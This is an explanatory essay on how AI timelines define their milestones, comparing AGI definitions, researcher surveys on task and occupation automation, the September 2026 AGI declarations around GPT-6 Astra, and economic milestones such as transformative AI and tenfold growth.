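# Automating most tasks or reaching AGI: which milestone AI timelines should use, and how to define it in economic terms

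## What is an AI timeline, and why does it need a milestone?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually give it as probabilities by year, for example a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2032, though in interviews they often shorten it to a single date or a range. The milestone is the event being forecast, with a rule for telling whether it has happened. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across all or most tasks. Definitions differ on every part of that phrase, which is partly why some forecasters prefer to forecast an economic event, such as the automation of most tasks that people now do for pay.

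People use AI timelines to make decisions that are hard to reverse. A student choosing a profession wants to know whether employers will still be hiring for it in ten years. An AI safety researcher will choose quick, rough methods if powerful systems are three years away, and can choose slower, fundamental work if they are twenty years away. Legislators must choose between writing rules now and waiting for better evidence. Investors have the most money at stake. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who described society as making "literally a trillion dollar bet" that AGI is close.

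Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, at around 2030 in May 2026 and at 2028 or 2029 that October. The article links the change partly to progress with AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own. Hassabis had set a very high bar for AGI in January, when, as Marcus quotes him in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he required all human cognitive capabilities, up to inventing a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skill. From the dates alone, we cannot tell whether he had seen faster progress or had begun to date an easier event. Hassabis also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public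 take the technology more seriously, a legitimate aim but a different one from forecasting.

An AI milestone is usable in a forecast when it has a stated event, a test and someone to judge the result. In a forecast of rain in Oslo tomorrow, the event is a measurable amount of water, the test is a gauge, and the weather service reads the gauge. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can count afterwards how often it rained. If an AI milestone lacks these three things, nobody can check a forecast of 50% by 2028, and two people who name different years may not disagree.

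Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has partly supplied these parts. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* that Legg gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Under his test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's details then spend months looking for weak points, and the system qualifies only if they find none. Someone still has to choose the tasks and appoint the teams, but two people who accepted the procedure could use it to check a forecast.

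### General and specialised systems

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when the researcher Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, which the AI evaluation organisation METR reproduces in its short briefing *AGI*, already included usefulness at work. It covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

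Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it was later invented a second time. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls looking for a new book title because the provisional one, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Legg, who had earlier worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after adopting the term. It caught on among computer scientists who were frustrated with the narrowness of their field, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

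They had in mind the narrowness of specialised systems, which are AI systems built for one kind of task. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a well-known example. In Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026), Hassabis cited it as a tool for a specialised area. Breadth is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, whereas the first large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, could attempt almost any question but answered many of them badly. Musser uses this contrast to argue that people have lately conflated being general with being better than humans. A specialised system could take over a valuable kind of work while AGI is still far off, so a timeline's date for AGI need not be the date when a given job changes.

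### From a test result to a changed economy

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks. A task is one unit of work, such as entering a bill into the accounts, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks done by one worker. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. It can remove one task from an occupation and leave the rest, so counting automated tasks does not measure job losses.

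Between a laboratory result and a change in the economy lie several steps, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Step | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A system can do the task under test conditions | A score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems |
| Feasibility | The system could do the task at work, at acceptable quality and cost | A trial on real work that counts errors and expenses |
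| Adoption | Firms actually use the system for the task | Surveys and records of use |
| Impact | Wages, employment or output change | Economic statistics |

A clerk who processes invoices opens a supplier's bill, compares it with the order and the delivery note, enters the amount under the right budget heading, queries anything odd and schedules the payment. Current AI systems appear well able to do this. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, can fill out online forms, update customer records and manipulate spreadsheets (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Its test scores are respectable but uneven. Business Standard's *GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating workflows with many steps.

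Suppose a system does better than that and gets 97% of invoices right. Whether it is feasible to use depends on how much the mistakes in the other 3% cost. In an invented example, a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and pays a clerk $30 an hour to handle ten an hour, which comes to $3,000. The AI system costs 20 cents an invoice, or $200, and makes 30 mistakes. If each mistake costs $50 to fix, the total is $1,700 and the firm saves money. If each costs $100, because payments have gone to the wrong supplier and someone has to recover them, the total is $3,200 with the same accuracy, and the clerk is cheaper (assuming, for simplicity, that the clerk makes no mistakes).

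A firm may not switch to an AI system even if it would save money, because it has to connect the system to its accounts, satisfy its auditors and decide who answers for a wrong payment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has argued that the connection problem is shrinking. Companies used to need purpose-built connections between an AI model and each piece of software, but a model that works through the screen, as an employee does, can bypass many of them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he also said that businesses would need guardrails, oversight and a way to track what the systems do. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations.

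Impact is even harder to predict from the earlier steps. Once the system handles the invoices, the firm might cut the clerk's hours, take on more business with the same staff, or move the clerk to disputed bills and late payers, which are part of the same occupation but which the system handles less well. According to METR's briefing, the effect of even full AGI on jobs and wages is contested and depends on the pace of adoption, the speed of technical progress and regulatory barriers. "AI can process invoices" could therefore be true of tests in one year, of most firms several years later, and of clerks' wages even later or never. A forecast is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which of these is meant.

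### The declarations of September 2026

AGI is the most widely used milestone, but the release of Astra showed that there is no agreed rule for deciding when it has been reached. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Brockman as saying of AGI at the launch press briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He left others to decide whether the model met their own definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the spring he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", but he gave no scale that others could use to measure the remainder.

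OpenAI did not repeat the claim in its launch materials. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in its contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had not turned out that way. He said the threshold most people have in mind might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

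Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived," congratulating OpenAI on Astra. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips used to train the model, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was already here, but he was then using a test that Fridman supplied, which Fortune (2026) describes as whether an AI could start a technology business and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang had in mind an app that goes viral and then fades, and he gave AI agents no chance of building another Nvidia. He offered no test in September, and Marcus replied within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has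 Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Legg, who had suggested the term AGI for Goertzel's book, thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved it. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he stood by his 50% estimate for minimal AGI by 2028. A Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that Legg thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition. According to Inc. Russia, he has since raised his estimate to 65%, after a run of scientific results in late November that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

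Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Legg's employer competes with OpenAI, but more courtesy or disclosure would not have ended the argument. They largely agreed on what Astra had scored but disagreed about what a score would have to show. News reports even gave different versions of "OpenAI's own definition". Franzen quoted the company's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Fortune's launch report (2026) gave it as all economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model could meet one of these definitions and fail the other two.

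There was also no agreed test for AGI. The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which do not allow this. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said that neither score was proof of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reviewed decades of proposed tests and found none that researchers generally accept. One of the more concrete proposals comes from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who named ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Neither Brockman nor Huang had agreed to it, and no regulator or other body is responsible for certifying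 AGI.

The evidence also came mostly from benchmark scores and demonstrations. These are weak evidence of whether a firm could hand over its invoices at an acceptable cost, and even weaker evidence of whether firms have done so or how clerks' pay has changed. Someone choosing a career may care mainly about adoption and pay. Those changes may come too late for a safety researcher, because a dangerous capability can exist before any firm uses it.

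Anyone who makes or reads an AI timeline must answer two questions before arguing about years. The first is which event the forecast should date: the arrival of a general system, the automation of most tasks by whatever systems can do them, or "transformative AI", which changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is how to define that event so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has happened.

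## What does "everything a human can do" leave open, and how far does the wording move forecasts?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a human, but AI companies make the comparison in different ways. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares three of them. Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A machine that only equalled humans could meet Microsoft's and Google's definitions but not OpenAI's. None of the companies specifies which humans it means. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that it could be the best human at each task, a randomly chosen one or an average.

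Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls these gaps hidden parameters: "which humans, at which tasks, under what conditions of access and effort". Cost, supervision and adoption are hidden parameters too. Any of these can change whether a system meets the definition, even when everyone agrees about what it can do.

### The choices inside the phrase

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has compared the coding ability of the company's model Claude to that of its top software engineers, according to Fletcher and Vu Khan. If she is right, Claude far exceeds the median adult, who cannot program at all, and probably the median programmer too. It could still fail a test that requires beating the best programmer at everything programmers do. Forecasters use both typical humans and the best humans as benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting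 and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists one definition that requires doing most professions as well as a typical human. Another, "top human-expert dominating AI", requires matching or exceeding the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"Everything a human can do" may or may not include physical work. GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms and manipulate spreadsheets, which is the relevant kind of work if only cognitive tasks count. If every task counts, it fails on its own because it has no hands to wire a new house. Some tasks also require the worker to be human. A language model could read a trial transcript and might reach the same verdict as most juries, but only a person can serve on a jury. If a definition includes such tasks, no machine can meet it until the law changes, however capable the machine is.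 A definition can exclude them, but whoever writes the exclusion must decide where it stops, since many people would prefer a human priest, footballer or nurse.

It also matters whether one system must do everything. AlphaFold predicts protein structures but cannot enter an invoice, so it fails any definition that requires a single general system, but it counts toward one that lets different AI systems cover different tasks. It is also unclear what counts as a single system. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and a judge would have to decide whether that memory is part of the system or outside help.

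Definitions also set different limits on cost. The best-known survey definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows them to cost up to five times as much. By mid-August 2026, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of spending was using more than $7,000 of AI a day at list prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If $7,000 of AI use produced the same output as an engineer who costs $2,000 a day, the AI would cost 3.5 times as much as the human, which meets the institute's limit but not the stricter one. Speed matters too, because an answer that takes ten minutes is fast enough for a tax return but too slow for a live phone call.

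The reliability required can also reverse a verdict. METR measures AI systems by the length of software task, in hours of human work, that they can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026 it put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success. That may be good enough for a client who can check the work and retry failed attempts, but a client who needs 99 successes in 100 cannot hand the model a three-hour task. Real work may also be harder than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that OpenAI's internal data show much slower growth in task length than METR's chart would predict.

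Definitions often omit supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, while people set the priorities and assess the results. Agents rarely did high-level planning. The system meets a definition that requires completing research tasks someone else has specified, but not one that requires machines to do research unaided.

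A task can also be feasible to automate before firms can adopt the system that does it. In September 2026, any task that Astra could do at an acceptable cost was feasible to automate, but most firms could not yet use Astra because OpenAI had not released it to them.

### Every task or every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers give the best evidence of how much wording matters, because some have put differently worded questions to similar people at the same time. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 completed the survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

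Most respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition was deliberately more demanding than an earlier survey's, which required only that a machine do most professions as well as a typical human. A smaller group forecast full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

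*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated both questions in an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six venues. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
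|---|---|---|
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | Within 45 years | Within 122 years |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| Respondents to the question in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is odd because the two events are nearly the same. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they could not automate. If anything, "every task" is the stricter condition, since it could include things that nobody does for a living. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and both excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself.

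Even more strangely, the 2016 estimates put the automation of AI research decades after HLMI. AI research consists of tasks, so HLMI would already cover it. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the estimates were 30 years for HLMI and 109 years for automating the job of AI researcher. For North America, they were 74 and 124 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They write that if the two questions describe the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on how a question is worded. They also offer more specific explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some forecasts of full automation may allow for a war or a collapse. The question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople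 and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or assumed that full automation meant adoption, despite being told otherwise.

Asking respondents to name an occupation that would be automated late seems the most plausible of these causes. Full automation requires automating every occupation, and respondents had just thought of one that might take a long time. The explanation about physical work fits their answers less well. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Healthcare includes skilled manual work such as surgery, but no category of manual trades reached the top five.

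Confusion with adoption is also plausible, because professional readers have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues write that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, which the question had expressly ruled out. (Language models did most of the drafting of their review, and the human authors checked it.)

The averaging may have widened the gap further. Suppose 40% of respondents give full automation almost no chance in the next hundred years. The average then reaches 10% when the other 60% are, on average, 17% sure, but it reaches 50% only when they are 83% sure. A sceptical minority can therefore delay the 50% date by decades but affect the 10% date much less. The 2023 results fit this pattern, with the two milestones ten years apart at 10% and 69 years apart at 50%.

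The format of the question changed the HLMI date even when the definition stayed the same. The survey team gave half the respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. The two groups' answers should have agreed, but the first put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines a date of roughly 2040 with one of roughly 2057.

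Some of these predictions have already turned out badly wrong. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI three years later. The gap between the two wordings is still informative, because both groups answered in the same season and had seen the same AI systems.

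### Ninety per cent of tasks

Forecasters can avoid the hardest cases by asking about a share of tasks instead of all of them. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI would be able to match or exceed a typical human at a given share of all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay. For the higher shares, they asked separately about a collection of systems and about one broadly capable system.

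| Share of paid tasks | Many systems between them | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | No question |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

*Median number of years, from 2018, until a 50% chance.*

Respondents expected going from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as reaching 90%. Requiring a single system added 7.5 years at 90% but nothing at 99%, possibly because covering nearly every paid task would take most of the breadth of a general system anyway. The single-system result is fragile, however. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the full probability curves, a six-year gap appeared at 99%. The mean answers at 90% even had one broad system arriving sooner than many systems, in 61 years rather than 65, which makes no sense because a broad system would also pass the looser test. A few very late answers can distort a mean in this way.

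Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a similar threshold in a survey begun in late 2019, which yielded usable forecasts from 296 researchers. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers about HLMI by the same method. The date for 90% of tasks was two years later than the date for every task, though it should have been earlier.

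Respondents may skim the definition and report when they expect something like human-level AI. Or researchers may have become more cautious between the surveys, which would have hidden the effect of the easier wording. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people who had answered the original HLMI question in 2016 to answer it again, and the group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. That fits the second explanation, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

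The two surveys also give different dates for almost the same threshold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' date is 2043, 25 years from 2018, while Zhang and colleagues' is 2060. The format of the questions may explain much of this 17-year gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave everyone probabilities and asked for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues used both this format and the reverse, in which respondents are given years and asked for probabilities. One of the three conferences where Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited was also on human-level AI, and people there gave shorter timelines than those at the other two. If only the headline dates are compared, these differences in method could be mistaken for a change in expert opinion.

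### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute put a more precise question to its panel of AI experts between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The event counts as having happened when more than half of the panel's members agree that such a system exists. This definition settles most of the choices above, but it doesn't specify how much supervision the system may have.

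The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 2047. Without the assumption that it happens before 2100, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so the year with even odds would be later. A footnote to the same results describes AGI differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

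The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. An "Automated Coder" exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

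A later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

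The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. An AI company could prefer automated researchers to human ones before any system outperforms leading lawyers, teachers and psychologists at most of their work. But the two groups also disagree about AI progress itself. The median expert on the institute's panel did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030, which is hard to reconcile with an automated researcher in 2027. Sarma and colleagues also find that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and the same information.

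The two forecasts were also made six months apart, so the later one could take more news into account, and the panel may have expected progress to be too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too.

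Other recent dates refer to different events or leave the event undefined. Sarma and colleagues report a date of about 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026, under criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in almost every domain, may arrive as soon as 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions every year but doesn't define AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to grade this one.

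Such forecasts are hard to put on one chart. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares well-known forecasters under a shared definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its author admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the November forecasts, distinguishes systems that could fully automate AI research from systems that could do all digital tasks, and warns that "different people are talking about different things".

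### A definition built from human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to rescue a capability definition, and it sets economics aside. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers had mostly debated general intelligence without using this literature, even though psychologists already had a definition.

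The scheme gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with example tasks, such as recalling the gist of a story or finding a path through a maze. A system's points add up to its AGI score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for these two models, so 57% is not the score of a current system.

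This settles several choices that "everything a human can do" leaves open. The comparison is with an educated adult rather than the best expert in each field, the tasks are mental, and adoption plays no part. People can test a system by hand and reword the questions, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers.

The scheme also exposes what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model may appear to remember a project because it can reread all the files each time, or appear to know a fact because it can search the web. Neither replaces a working long-term memory. That is a good reason to withhold points when defining human-like intelligence, but a firm may not care how a model remembers its suppliers if the model processes their invoices correctly.

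The weights are more arbitrary, and the paper acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, so a score based only on those four would be 90%. Multiplying the ten scores together, on the view that a serious weakness cannot be offset, would give it a total of zero because it scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores, warning that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory storage and be badly impaired.

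The human standard is also higher than it sounds. A score of 100% represents mastery of every area tested, which takes more than a college degree. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of the sample questions, which cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and contrapposto in ancient sculpture. The examples are specific to English, and two graders may reach different scores.

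*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that language models lack something most humans have. It compares them to a hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as requested and then says it looks awful. The post acknowledges that this quality is hard to define, which makes it difficult to add to any test.

The paper also hasn't ended the argument over what counts as AGI. Marcus is one of its authors, but Forrester notes that in the dispute over Astra he turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Hendrycks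 and colleagues' definition uses the same human standard as the claim but did not support it, because the systems had gaps in basic abilities such as memory. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so these results are more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value. They argue that a specialised technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, so economic value doesn't prove generality. They also state that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes economically obsolete. A student choosing a profession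 would need a forecast of something closer to Replacement AI than the year in which a model first scores 100%.

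## What is gained by defining the milestone by its effects?

People want AI timelines because advanced AI would have consequences for them. Those consequences depend on which work AI takes over, and it makes little difference whether one system does all of that work or a hundred systems share it. The milestone should therefore name the consequence. A forecaster could, for example, estimate when the change that a student choosing a profession cares about will happen, and leave open which machines will cause it.

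Most people who use timelines care about consequences, but some researchers want to know whether a machine can understand the world as a person does. For those researchers, a definition based on mental abilities is the right one.

The claim that the number of systems makes little difference works well for jobs whose tasks stay the same, but less well when the work keeps changing. If one program takes over a clerk's invoices and another takes over the disputed bills, the clerk is as redundant as if one general system had taken both. But a clerk who moves to a new task may be safe from specialised programs until someone builds one for that task, whereas a general system might pick it up in days. Generality could therefore make job losses happen sooner, which is a good reason to consider it when estimating the date, even though the milestone is still the loss of the job.

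The argument also assumes that the consequence can be defined well enough to tell whether it has happened, and defining it has proved to be the hard part.

### Transformative AI

The best-known milestone defined by its effects is transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to compare AI with other causes it might fund. He chose these two revolutions because he considered them the most significant developments in history, and he wanted to know whether AI could match them.

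Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- **Science:** AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs:** AI could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
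- **AI-centred technology:** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky meant this definition to be easier to satisfy than AGI. A machine that could perform any intellectual task would probably meet the jobs criterion, but AI could also transform the world by outperforming people in a few fields. His example is AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

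The jobs criterion is about feasibility, although the general definition is about effects, so AI could meet it before any firm had dismissed anyone. The other two criteria partly depend on what people later decide was the main driver of a transition, which could take decades to settle. Karnofsky acknowledges that his detailed definition is "far from precise" and that AI could satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

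### A tenfold increase in growth

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, replaced the historical comparison with a number. By Cotra's figures, world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase in the growth rate. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold increase. World output now grows by 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30% a year.

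An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 20% growth, world output would more than double in four years.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | About 690 years |
| 1% (after 1850) | 70 years |
| 2–3% (now) | 23–35 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |

Defining the milestone by a growth rate lets people outside AI see whether they disagree with a forecast. An economist who expects 2% growth until 2100 might not object to a forecast of AGI by 2050, but could not accept a forecast of 20% growth by then. Tom Davidson examined this conflict in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Cotra had given transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. In the most comprehensive survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert gave a 90% chance that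 output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the organisers had shown the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not prompted them to think about advanced AI.

Davidson concluded that annual growth above 30% by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He argues that for most of history, more people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it if higher output paid for more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas.

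Economists have welcomed this kind of definition for similar reasons. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend the economist Pascual Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms because this allows rigorous discussion of AGI's effects.

The threshold is open to question because it depends on which historical baseline one uses. In the data Davidson cites, world growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400. If that was the normal rate before the Industrial Revolution, growth rose only about threefold, and the same proportional increase today would mean growth of 7–10% a year. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* found, in what it calls a very crude analysis, that the revolution was almost perfectly in line with an older trend of accelerating growth.

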